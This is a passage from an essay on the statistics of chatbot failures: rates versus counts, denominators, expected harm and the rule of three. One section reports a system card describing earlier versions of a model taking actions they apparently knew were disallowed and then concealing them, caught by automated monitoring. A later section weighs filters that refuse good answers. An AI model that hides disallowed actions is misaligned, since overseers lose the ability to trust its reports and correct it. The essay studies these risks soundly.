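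The search includes every attempt that would have led to a post if the chatbot had misbehaved, even attempts by people who found nothing and kept quiet. If a thousand teams each try 10,000 prompts and one team reports a failure, the real search covered 10 million prompts and the ratio drops from 6,300 to about 10. Dyson saw a similar effect as a teenager, when he and his friends tested themselves for telepathy with a pack of cards. Their scores were spectacular at first and then sank toward chance, so the result depended on when they stopped. If a tester tries prompts until one goes wrong and publishes only that one, readers can't tell whether it took five attempts or fifty thousand.

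Even a well-documented test is evidence only about the kind of prompt the testers used. One failure in 10,000 attempts to break a chatbot suggests that such attempts succeed more often than very rarely, but it does not show that people asking for recipes face the same risk.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour

Some critics supply a denominator that doesn't match their numerator. In April 2026 The New York Times published an analysis of Google's AI Overviews that it had requested from the start-up Oumi. Oumi ran 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, through Google search in two rounds. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google moved to a newer model. The article, reprinted in The Star as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, combined the test results with Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year to get tens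 of millions of wrong answers every hour.

The sum is easy to redo:

5,000,000,000,000 searches / 8,760 hours ≈ 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 9% ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour.

TechSpot reported more than 57 million errors, which is what one gets by rounding the 9% error rate up to 10%. But the 9% was measured on overviews for benchmark questions, while the 571 million counts all searches. Multiplying them is valid only if Google shows an overview on every search and those overviews are wrong as often on real searches as on the benchmark.

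Both assumptions are doubtful. Google had removed overviews from at least one search, the one about cheese and pizza, and a person who types the name of their bank usually wants a link, not a fact. As for difficulty, The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary screening. Oumi also used its own AI model to check the answers, so some of the roughly 390 errors behind the 9% may be the checker's mistakes. A Google spokesman said that the study had "serious holes" and that the benchmark contains wrong information and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

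Google has a point about the benchmark, but its reply did not include an error rate for real searches. Suppose overviews appear on a fifth of searches and are wrong 2% of the time. The count is then

571 million × 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 2.3 million an hour,

less than a twentieth of the first estimate and still an enormous number. Both inputs are invented, which is rather the trouble with the published figure too. The Decoder's vaguer "millions of wrong answers every hour" is easier to defend.

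The improvement between October and February is better supported. Oumi used the same test both times, so the fall in the error rate from 15% to 9% doesn't depend on how many searches Google handles or how many of them show an overview. The fall might be larger or smaller on real searches.

The total includes trivial errors, such as an opening date for the Bob Marley museum that was off by a year. The Decoder noted that ordinary websites also contain mistakes, and that the study did not test whether users would have found better answers through the usual links than in the overviews.

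### Compared with what?

The need for a comparison is even clearer with mental health. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how often users show signs of serious distress, along with the improvement it saw after updating its model:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses |
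|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

(For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.)

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so journalists could turn the percentages into about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* is a typical headline. The multiplication is correct, but the article left out how many people in any group of 800 million would be in such distress.

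*AI in Psychotherapy*, a review article, gets the multiplication wrong. It starts from 2.4 billion messages and reports that 2.4 million a week show signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.01% of 2.4 billion is 240,000. If the 2.4 billion is really a daily total, as other figures for ChatGPT suggest, the weekly number would be about 1.7 million.

More importantly, these percentages describe the users' state, not the chatbot's behavior. A person who mentions a suicide plan is part of the 0.15% whether the chatbot gives a kind, sensible answer with a crisis line number or encourages them. The figures also don't identify who became ill because of the chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" deserves its own diagnosis, notes that one can't tell whether the 0.07% reflects psychosis in general or delusions associated with AI.

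Between 1.5% and 3.5% of people meet the criteria for a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives. Among 800 million people, that would be 12 to 28 million. So it is not surprising that half a million people show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and it would take other evidence to show that ChatGPT had made any of them ill. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it writes that such symptoms are "universally present in human societies".

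It would be just as wrong to conclude that ChatGPT's users are healthier than average because 0.07% is less than 1.5%. The first figure is based on signs in conversations over one week, while the second is based on diagnostic criteria over a lifetime. Many people with psychosis never mention their symptoms to a chatbot, so they are not counted in the first figure.

The mismatch in time alone can ruin the comparison. Take the 0.15% of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the same people show those signs every week, the share over a year is also 0.15%. If they are different people every week, it is

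52 × 0.15% = 7.8%.

According to American surveys, between 1% and 2% of adults make a suicide plan in a given year. That falls well inside the range, so ChatGPT's users might mention suicidal plans far less often than people in general make them, or considerably more often. OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing the share of users who mention such plans in a year.

To estimate harm, we also need to know what share of these conversations ChatGPT handles badly, which OpenAI has not published. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% is 250,000 messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT would give 25,000 bad answers a day if it answered one in ten of them badly, and 250 if it answered one in a thousand badly. The 65% reduction doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, because a fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.07% are both 65% reductions.

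Test results can't fill the gap, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for being likely to produce bad answers. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, its automated graders scored the updated model as 92% compliant with the desired behavior, up from 27% for the previous version, which leaves 8% of answers falling short. OpenAI warns that these error rates are not representative of average production traffic, so multiplying 250,000 by 8% would repeat the mistake in the count of Google's errors.

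The same caution applies to a March 2026 test in JAMA Psychiatry. Psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make, along with 79 ordinary ones (The Washington Times, 2026). Psychiatric News reported that ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to the psychotic ones. This is good evidence of a weakness, and the ordinary statements provide a useful baseline. But the researchers wrote the prompts, so the result doesn't measure how often ChatGPT responds inappropriately in real conversations.

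### Counting patients

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 accounts of harm from users, relatives and others close to them. Delusions appeared in 102 of them (55%), and in 50 of those 102 the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The study is useful for learning what such cases look like. Nearly half of the people with delusions believed the AI was conscious, and only about 6% of all the accounts mentioned earlier psychosis. But the study includes only cases where somebody thought a chatbot had caused harm. It therefore can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users, or that ChatGPT or any other chatbot validates half the delusions users express to it.

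For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for 215,712 mental-health patients at a medical center in Tennessee. They found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. With that denominator, the rate is 0.013%, or about one patient in 7,700. For 17 of the 28, it was their first psychotic episode.

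The paper states that its estimate of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The similarity is mostly coincidental, because the paper's figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a week and of messages. The paper also describes its estimate as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, although it divided by everyone who received mental-health care. If one in twenty of those patients had such a diagnosis, the share among them would be about 0.26%.

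A Danish study makes a better comparison. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, which found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. That is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, again by coincidence. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38 cases, or about one in 4,900 of all the patients. This is the same order of magnitude as the Tennessee result, and here the denominators are alike, since both teams counted psychiatric patients over about three years. Both also relied on staff notes.

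That reliance probably makes both rates too low. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish group, called its cases the tip of the iceberg, because a patient counts only if a clinician heard about the chatbot and recorded it. He also thinks part of the increase over time reflects greater awareness among staff.

Of the 28 American cases, 24 came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users. Bergson and colleagues mention the coincidence but stress that their study can't establish causation. More than half of the study period fell after the release, and ChatGPT's traffic grew enormously then, so one would expect most of the cases to fall there even if GPT-4o had been no worse than earlier models.

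Neither hospital study compared chatbot users with similar people who didn't use them. The Danish notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. Without a comparison group, the studies can't show how many of the patients who got worse would have done so anyway, or whether chatbots helped more people than they harmed.

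### Nine deaths and fifty

An argument between two chief executives in January 2026 left out nearly all of this. The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and a rival AI company, responded to a post tying ChatGPT to nine deaths by writing, "Don’t let your loved ones use ChatGPT." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered that almost a billion people use it and that some of them may be in very fragile mental states. He added that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

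Musk's warning had no denominator. Altman gave one for his own product but not for Musk's, where the obvious choice would be miles driven with Autopilot on. Even the number of deaths was open to dispute, since NDTV cited a 2024 report that linked Autopilot to just over two dozen. The two products also need different comparisons. One can compare crashes per mile with Autopilot to crashes per mile without it on similar roads, but it is much less clear what to compare a chatbot conversation to.

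Population suicide rates help only a little in judging whether ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. If a billion ChatGPT users resembled the world's population, roughly 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even without the chatbot. Nine deaths among so many users can't show that ChatGPT raises the risk. But a 1% increase in risk would mean 900 more deaths a year, which would be practically invisible in the total. Looking closely at individual conversations may be the only way to find them.

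### What critics can reasonably reply

Critics can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that the companies have the denominators. Only OpenAI can run a classifier over all of ChatGPT's traffic, and only Google knows what people search for and how often an overview appears. Google's complaint that a benchmark doesn't match its users' searches is somewhat unfair when outsiders have no way to sample them. In one attempt to get around the problem, UCSF (2026), the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, announced a study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The study should show much more clearly what chatbots said to people who became ill, though patients with mental illness are still not a representative sample of all users.

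Critics can also point out that not every claim is about a rate. If a company asserts that its safeguards prevent a certain kind of answer, one verified transcript of such an answer disproves the claim, even among billions of harmless messages.

A single case may also include many chances to fail. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped lead him to it. According to The Daily Aus, the court documents include data showing that he and the chatbot together mentioned suicide almost 1,300 times. If the family's account is right, the chatbot had hundreds of chances to respond well to the same person, and its failure can hardly have been a one-off error. That wouldn't show how many other users are in the same position, but it would be strong evidence of how the system behaved in a long conversation of that kind.

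However, lack of access doesn't excuse every missing number. Testers know how many prompts they tried, how they chose them and how many led to bad responses. The Wall Street Journal could have published this information about its conversations with Meta's chatbots without Meta's help.

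## What do defenders get wrong when they leave out the count?

Companies that defend a chatbot tend to leave out the count instead of the rate. They publish a rate, as Google did in 2024, or only call failures "rare", without saying how many there were or how bad they were. A rate is useful, and for some purposes it is the right number, but a company can't show with a rate alone that its product does little harm.

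### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average total damage that a product's failures do in some period:

expected harm = opportunities × rate × severity.

Expected harm is the number of conversations times the failure rate times the severity, which is the average harm per failure. The first two factors multiply to give the expected number of failures. A low failure rate limits only one of the three factors, and the other two can each vary by a factor of millions.

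Suppose a chatbot with 2.5 billion messages a day has two kinds of failure. In one message out of 10,000 it gets a shop's opening hours wrong, which costs the user ten cents' worth of time. In one message out of a billion it gives bad legal advice that costs the user $100,000. The daily harm is then

250,000 × $0.10 = $25,000 from the wrong opening hours, and

2.5 × $100,000 = $250,000 from the legal advice.

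The bad legal advice is 100,000 times rarer but does ten times as much harm. Dollars are a crude unit, and people will disagree about how to put a dollar value on a death or a psychotic episode, but a much rarer failure can do more harm in any unit.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). "Probability" can be read as the chance that a system causes harm at all during its use, which depends on the number of opportunities for harm, even though the definition doesn't seem to mention that number. A defender who reads it as the chance per message leaves out the number of opportunities, one of the three factors in risk.

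### A falling rate and a rising count

Improvement over time causes the same confusion. Take a chatbot that handles a billion messages a day and fails once in 100,000, which makes 10,000 failures a day. An update cuts the rate by 65%, the same fall that OpenAI reported for some of its mental-health categories. Meanwhile traffic triples:

3,000,000,000 × 0.35 × 1/100,000 = 10,500 failures a day.

If traffic triples while the rate of misbehavior falls by 65%, the count rises by 5%. In general, if traffic grows by a factor of k, the rate has to fall by more than 1 − 1/k before the count goes down. That threshold is two-thirds when traffic triples, and about 83% for the growth in ChatGPT's daily messages between June 2024 and June 2025.

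Whether users are safer depends on where the new traffic came from. If three times as many people each send as many messages as before, each user's risk has fallen by 65%, and the company is right to say so. If the same people send three times as many messages, each person's risk has risen by 5%. In either case, the people who deal with the consequences need the count, because a crisis line that takes calls from the chatbot's distressed users will get more calls than before even though each conversation is safer.

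An update can also change which failures remain. Suppose 1,000 of the original 10,000 daily failures were severe, and the update removed only mild ones. After traffic triples, the failure rate is 65% lower than before the update, but 3,000 of the 10,500 daily failures are severe, three times as many as before.

### Where "one in a million" comes from

In everyday speech "one in a million" means practically never, and US regulators have used the number in nearly that sense since the 1970s. The 1958 Delaney Clause barred additives that cause cancer from food. In 1962 Congress made an exception for animal drugs such as the growth hormone DES, provided that inspectors found "no residue" in the food. Joseph Rodricks, then a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (Rodricks, 2019) that chemists became able to detect smaller and smaller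 traces, so a drug that left no detectable residue one year could leave some the next, without any change in the meat. The FDA therefore needed a number small enough to treat as zero.

In its 1977 final rule, the FDA settled on a maximum risk of one in a million and called it "of insignificant public health concern". For comparison, it put the average person's risk of dying in a motor accident at about one in 4,000 a year. The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), still uses the figure as the maximum lifetime risk of cancer in test animals. The FDA assumes that this level means no significant increase in risk for people who eat the food.

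Other agencies adopted the one-in-a-million figure. The Environmental Protection Agency uses it to limit discharges from factories, according to Econlib's *Risk and Safety*. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, describes it as a common standard for cleaning up hazardous waste. The risk is usually measured over a 70-year lifetime, according to the University of Delaware's *Concept of De Minimis Risk*.

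So the regulators' figure is the added risk to one person from a lifetime of exposure. A chatbot failure in one message out of a million is a far larger risk. Someone who sends 25 messages a week for 50 years sends 65,000, and at that rate has about a 6.3% chance of at least one failure. That is some 63,000 times the FDA's limit. To bring the lifetime risk down to one in a million, the rate per message would have to be

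1/1,000,000 ÷ 65,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^−11,

or one in 65 billion. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the whole of ChatGPT would then produce one such failure every 26 days.

A standard written for cancer is too strict for advice about pizza. Econlib reports that many experts think regulators go too far even with cancer when they insist on essentially zero risk, and points out that everyone has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any given hour. Comparing chatbot failures to cancer risks makes sense only when the failures are about as bad as cancer, such as medical advice that kills. Even a lifetime risk limit of one in a million allows some cases. If all 340 million Americans ran exactly that risk, about 340 of them would get cancer from it, or about five a year.

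### Side effects, aircraft and truck wheels

Drug regulators also count per person. The European Commission's guideline on drug information sorts side effects into five frequency classes, by the share of patients who get them. For someone who sends 1,300 messages a year, each class corresponds to a certain failure rate per message, if failures fall evenly on all users:

| Class | Patients affected | Matching failure rate per message |
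|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 1 in 12,000 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 130,000 to 1 in 12,000 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 1.3 million to 1 in 130,000 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 13 million to 1 in 1.3 million |
| Very rare | fewer than 1 in 10,000 | less than 1 in 13 million |

A failure in one message in a million would therefore count as an "uncommon" side effect over a year, one class above "rare". Drug companies also have to list known side effects in the lowest class, which affect fewer than one person in 10,000.

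Aviation regulators decide how likely a failure may be based on how severe it would be. Under US and European guidance for large passenger aircraft, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing, and probably kill many people, must be "extremely improbable". That means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. For less serious failures, the limit is one in 10 million or one in 100,000, depending on severity.

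The European guidance also explains where the billion comes from. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided this total rate equally among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each. Chatbot companies usually publish a rate for a single kind of failure without any such total. If a chatbot has a hundred kinds of serious failure and each occurs once in 100 million messages, a serious failure of some kind occurs once in a million messages.

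The aviation limit for a given catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour, is safe enough partly because there are so few flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would have such a failure once a century on average. A chatbot that handles 2.5 billion messages a day, with one failure per billion messages, would fail two or three times a day on average.

American judges have considered how many failures make a defect in a vehicle. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted a 1966 law requiring carmakers to notify owners of safety defects. General Motors had put 810,000 wheels of one type on about 200,000 pickup trucks, and some of them broke. The government submitted sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 failures. Its statistician projected that the government would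 have found 1,503 failures if it had contacted every owner it knew had reported one.

That projection comes to about one wheel in 540. General Motors could have gotten a smaller number by choosing another denominator. If each wheel had traveled 50,000 miles, there was one failure for every 27 million miles of wheel travel.

The judges decided that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. In a footnote, they said this number must be more than trivial but normally will not be a substantial percentage of the parts produced. Relevant factors include the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and how important the part is to safe driving. Carmakers don't have to build parts that never fail, and failures from ordinary wear and tear don't count.

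General Motors argued that the wheels broke because owners overloaded their trucks with campers, much as chatbot makers blame odd use. The judges replied that normal operation includes any misuse that a maker can reasonably foresee, and they quoted the company's own lawyer as saying "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". For a part designed to last as long as the truck, the government could make its case from the number of failures without showing their cause. General Motors then had to prove that the failures came from gross abuse that it couldn't have foreseen. The judges sent the case back to the lower court because the evidence on that point was in dispute.

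This law doesn't cover chatbots, but its test of foreseeable misuse would suit them well. A company that offers a chatbot to a billion people can foresee that some will ask silly questions, some will be 14 years old, and some will be in despair, even if it can't foresee every elaborate trick for getting around its safeguards.

In a later case, *United States v. General Motors* (1988), the D.C. Circuit contrasted the circumstantial evidence before it with the broken wheels in the 1975 case, which had been "tell-tale, eloquent manifestations of a defect". A verified transcript of a chatbot's bad answer is rather like a broken wheel, but the link between that answer and a later death is usually circumstantial.

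### What companies must report

Two recent laws require AI companies to report each serious incident, and neither exempts a company because its failure rate is low.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the reporting rule in the EU's AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report "any serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or is part of a widespread breach of EU law. Whether an incident is serious depends on its outcome, regardless of how many people use the system. A single death qualifies, as does serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, even if the system led to it only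 indirectly.

For now the duty covers few systems. The Act generally applies from August 2, 2026, according to the timetable as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the same amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, now start on December 2, 2027. Even then, an ordinary chatbot isn't on that list. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55, and the chapter that contains it has applied since August 2025.

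According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one purpose of Article 73 is to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. To detect these patterns, authorities will need usage figures as well as incident reports, since a widely used system can produce more reports than a worse one with few users. Article 73 does not require providers to include those figures when they report an incident.

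California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. Large developers must report certain incidents within 15 days, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materializes (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a threat is imminent, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

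The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the state's reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't require a rate or a number of uses. The public won't see the reports, but CalMatters (2025) reports that the state's emergency office will begin summarizing incidents in 2027.

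SB 53 therefore deals with very large events, and one user's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify. Under EU law, a single death would qualify if a covered system had led to it, even indirectly.

### When one event is too many

For some harms the expected count is beside the point, because a single event would be a catastrophe. The number to look at is then the chance of at least one. Suppose AI systems take a billion actions a day, which makes 365 billion a year, and society wants the yearly chance of a catastrophe to stay below one in 1,000. If actions fail independently, the rate p per action has to satisfy

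1 − (1 − p)^365,000,000,000 < 0.001,

p < 0.001 / 365,000,000,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^−15.

At a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a million would mean a thousand catastrophes a day, and the aviation limit of one in a billion would mean one a day. A rate of one in 365 trillion would mean one every thousand years.

Most actions can't cause a catastrophe. If only one action in a million could, the limit for those actions would be 2.7 × 10^−9, or about one in 365 million. Keeping a system away from dangerous actions can reduce the risk as much as making it a million times more reliable, and is probably much easier.

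Backups also help, and aircraft engineers use them to reach such low failure rates. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. If an independent safeguard stopped all but one in 10,000 of an AI system's catastrophic actions, the system itself would only need to keep its rate of such actions down to about 2.7 × 10^−11. But a safeguard may not be independent if it is another language model with similar training, because an input that confuses one may well confuse both.

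The actions are probably not independent either, since millions of copies of one model will tend to react alike to the same situation. If failures come in bursts, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is lower than the formula gives, but several may happen together. The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that build up from many small actions, because it treats each action as harmful or harmless by itself.

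### Rarer failures of a more capable model

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026), a report on the testing of its new model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a few cases in which earlier versions took actions they seemed to recognize as disallowed and then tried to conceal them. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. Automated monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found clear cover-ups in fewer than one transcript in a million. The company found no clear case in the final version, but cautioned that the rate might be higher where a cover-up is a more obvious option.

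Anthropic also reported seeing a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. It did not publish the total number of interactions, although even three cover-ups at a rate below one in 100,000 would imply more than 300,000 interactions. In a product with 2.5 billion interactions a day, a rate of one in 100,000 would mean 25,000 cases a day, but Anthropic released this model only to a limited group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

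Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released up to then, meaning that its behavior came closest to what its makers intended. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the better guide for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and people give it more freedom, watch it less closely, and find its methods harder to follow.

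In terms of expected harm, the rate falls while opportunities and severity rise. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task, but people give it three times as many tasks and each failure does four times the damage. Expected harm then changes by a factor of

0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6.

These numbers are invented, and Anthropic did not publish real ones. As Anthropic argued, total risk can rise when the rate falls. The incidents give this some support, since Anthropic found that this model's reckless actions were unusually rare but tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of its predecessors. Anthropic still concluded that the model's benefits, especially for cybersecurity, justified risks that seemed manageable. It urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

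### One rate, two causes

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model in these incidents was trying to complete a user's task by unwanted means, and its researchers found internal activity associated with concealment during them. The incidents can have a definite cause like this despite their low rate, because an overall rate depends on both how often a situation arises and how often the system fails in it, as with political bias.

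A rate of one failure per million messages could come from random errors that are equally likely in every message. It could also come from a system that always fails in one situation and never in any other, if that situation arises once in a million messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, both would produce about 2,500 failures, and their daily counts would look much the same.

A simple way to tell them apart is to run a failed conversation again from the same starting point, as a company with the logs can do. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one more failure in 100 tries:

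| How often the situation arises | How often the system fails in it | Overall rate | Chance of a repeat in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.01% |
| 1 message in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 9.5% |
| 1 message in 1 million | Always | 1 in 1 million | 100% |

A repeat is strong evidence against pure noise. A hundred clean runs are weaker evidence for pure noise, because they would also be the usual result in the middle case. The test also requires the same model and settings, which the company may have changed since the failure.

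The cause matters because a failure tied to a situation can become common overnight. If a video teaches people the question that triggers it, and that question goes from one message in a million to one in 1,000, the daily count of failures rises from 2,500 to 2.5 million with no change to the model. Anyone who knows the right situation can also produce the failure at will. Publicity doesn't make noise more common, and nobody can exploit it on purpose.

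Failures tied to a situation also happen more to the people who are often in it. Similarly, the judges in the General Motors case noted that a part might be defective in police cars, which get rougher use, but not in family cars. But these failures are often easier to repair, because engineers who find the situation know where to look. A company that has assumed the failures were due to chance has no reason to search for the situation that causes them.

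### Benefits, alternatives and filters

One good reply defenders have to an argument from counts is that benefits also grow with use. The two failures in the earlier dollar example cost $275,000 a day. If the average message is worth one cent to its user, 2.5 billion messages a day produce $25 million in benefits. Doubling the traffic doubles both the cost and the benefits, so a large count can't turn a useful product into a harmful one, provided the rates and the average severity stay the same.

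The reply has limits, because the cents that other people gain do nothing for the person who loses $100,000, and a product can do far more good than harm and still have a fault that its maker ought to repair. If repairing the bad legal advice costs $1 million, the repair pays for itself in four days at 2.5 billion messages a day, but would take 4,000 days, or about 11 years, for a chatbot with a thousandth of the traffic. The cost of finding and fixing a fault depends little on how many people use the product, while the harm prevented grows with every user. So the largest companies have the strongest reason to repair faults that a small company could reasonably leave alone.

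Defenders can also point out that the alternatives sometimes fail too. People who don't ask a chatbot about a rash may ask a friend, read a worse web page or do nothing. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one medical answer out of 10,000, and the web pages people would otherwise have read give it in one out of 5,000, moving a million questions to the chatbot reduces the number of dangerous answers from 200 to 100. The judges in 1975 took the same view when they listed the failure rates of comparable parts among the relevant facts.

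This reply works only if somebody measures the alternative and the chatbot replaces it. If people ask the chatbot three million questions because asking is so easy, when they would have looked up only one million on web pages, it gives 300 dangerous answers where web pages would have given 200. The extra two million questions may also bring benefits, but somebody would have to measure those too. A chatbot may also give the same wrong answer about snakebites to everyone who asks, while a friend with the same wrong idea misleads a few people.

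The hardest reply to get around concerns filters. Suppose a company adds a filter that catches 99% of failures and wrongly blocks only one good answer in 1,000. If one answer in a million is a failure, then on an average day the filter stops

2,500 × 0.99 = 2,475 failures

and blocks about 2.5 million good answers. That makes roughly 1,000 needless refusals for every failure prevented. If the failure is a wrong opening time, the filter is absurd. If it is an answer that could get somebody killed, a thousand annoyed users may be a fair price, but some of those refusals will also do harm, for instance to a nurse who asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid giving one.

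A filter blocks fewer good answers for each failure it prevents when the company knows where failures occur. If they all fall in 1% of the traffic, and the filter runs only there, it blocks about 25,000 good answers a day, or ten for every failure prevented. Better training can also reduce failures without increasing refusals. In Anthropic's tests, attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as with the company's previous leading model, and Mythos Preview refused no more legitimate requests.

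## What does a small number of known failures say about the true rate?

All these calculations start from a known rate. More often, the public has only a handful of confirmed failures, or a company's statement that it knows of none, and has to estimate the rate from that. How well it can do this depends mostly on who looked for failures and how thoroughly.

### When somebody checks every message

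In the easiest case, reviewers read n randomly chosen messages and would recognize any failure. Suppose they find none. The rate could still be above zero, because a chatbot that fails once in a million messages will usually get through a thousand without trouble. If failures are independent, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

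(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 article. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out a disaster rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

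Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same arithmetic to OpenAI's models. They tested each model on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and note that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in a sample that size. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a clean sample of 100,000 is therefore compatible with as many as 75,000 failures daily. Reviewers would need three million clean messages to lower the upper bound to one in a million, and more than a full day of clean ChatGPT traffic to lower it to one in a billion.

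The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a sample with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. Calculating that chance also requires a prior, which is a judgment of how plausible the various rates were before anyone looked at the sample.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that priors are especially valuable when nobody has seen the event yet, and that cautious upper bounds can distort later calculations. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 messages for 20 kinds of failure and find none. Each kind has an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, and the 20 bounds add up to 60 in 100,000. But the reviewers also found zero failures in total, so the upper bound for all kinds together is still 3 in 100,000. The sum is twenty times too high because it combines the worst cases for all 20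 kinds.

An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the true rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study of failure rates in ChatGPT by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, adds half a failure to every count before comparing rates. For a sample of 100,000 with no failures, that gives an estimate of one in 200,000, a sixth of the upper bound.

Reviewers don't recognize everything, and Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for kinds of misbehavior they weren't already tracking. They found none. The rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 233,000, but they claimed only to be able to detect rates above 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. They assumed that their audit would reliably pick up a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they wanted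 no more than a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. Those conditions require an expected count of 20 instead of the 3 used in the rule of three. If the same threshold applied to all of ChatGPT's traffic, an unknown kind of misbehavior could occur about 70,000 times a day without crossing it.

### When the reviewers find a few

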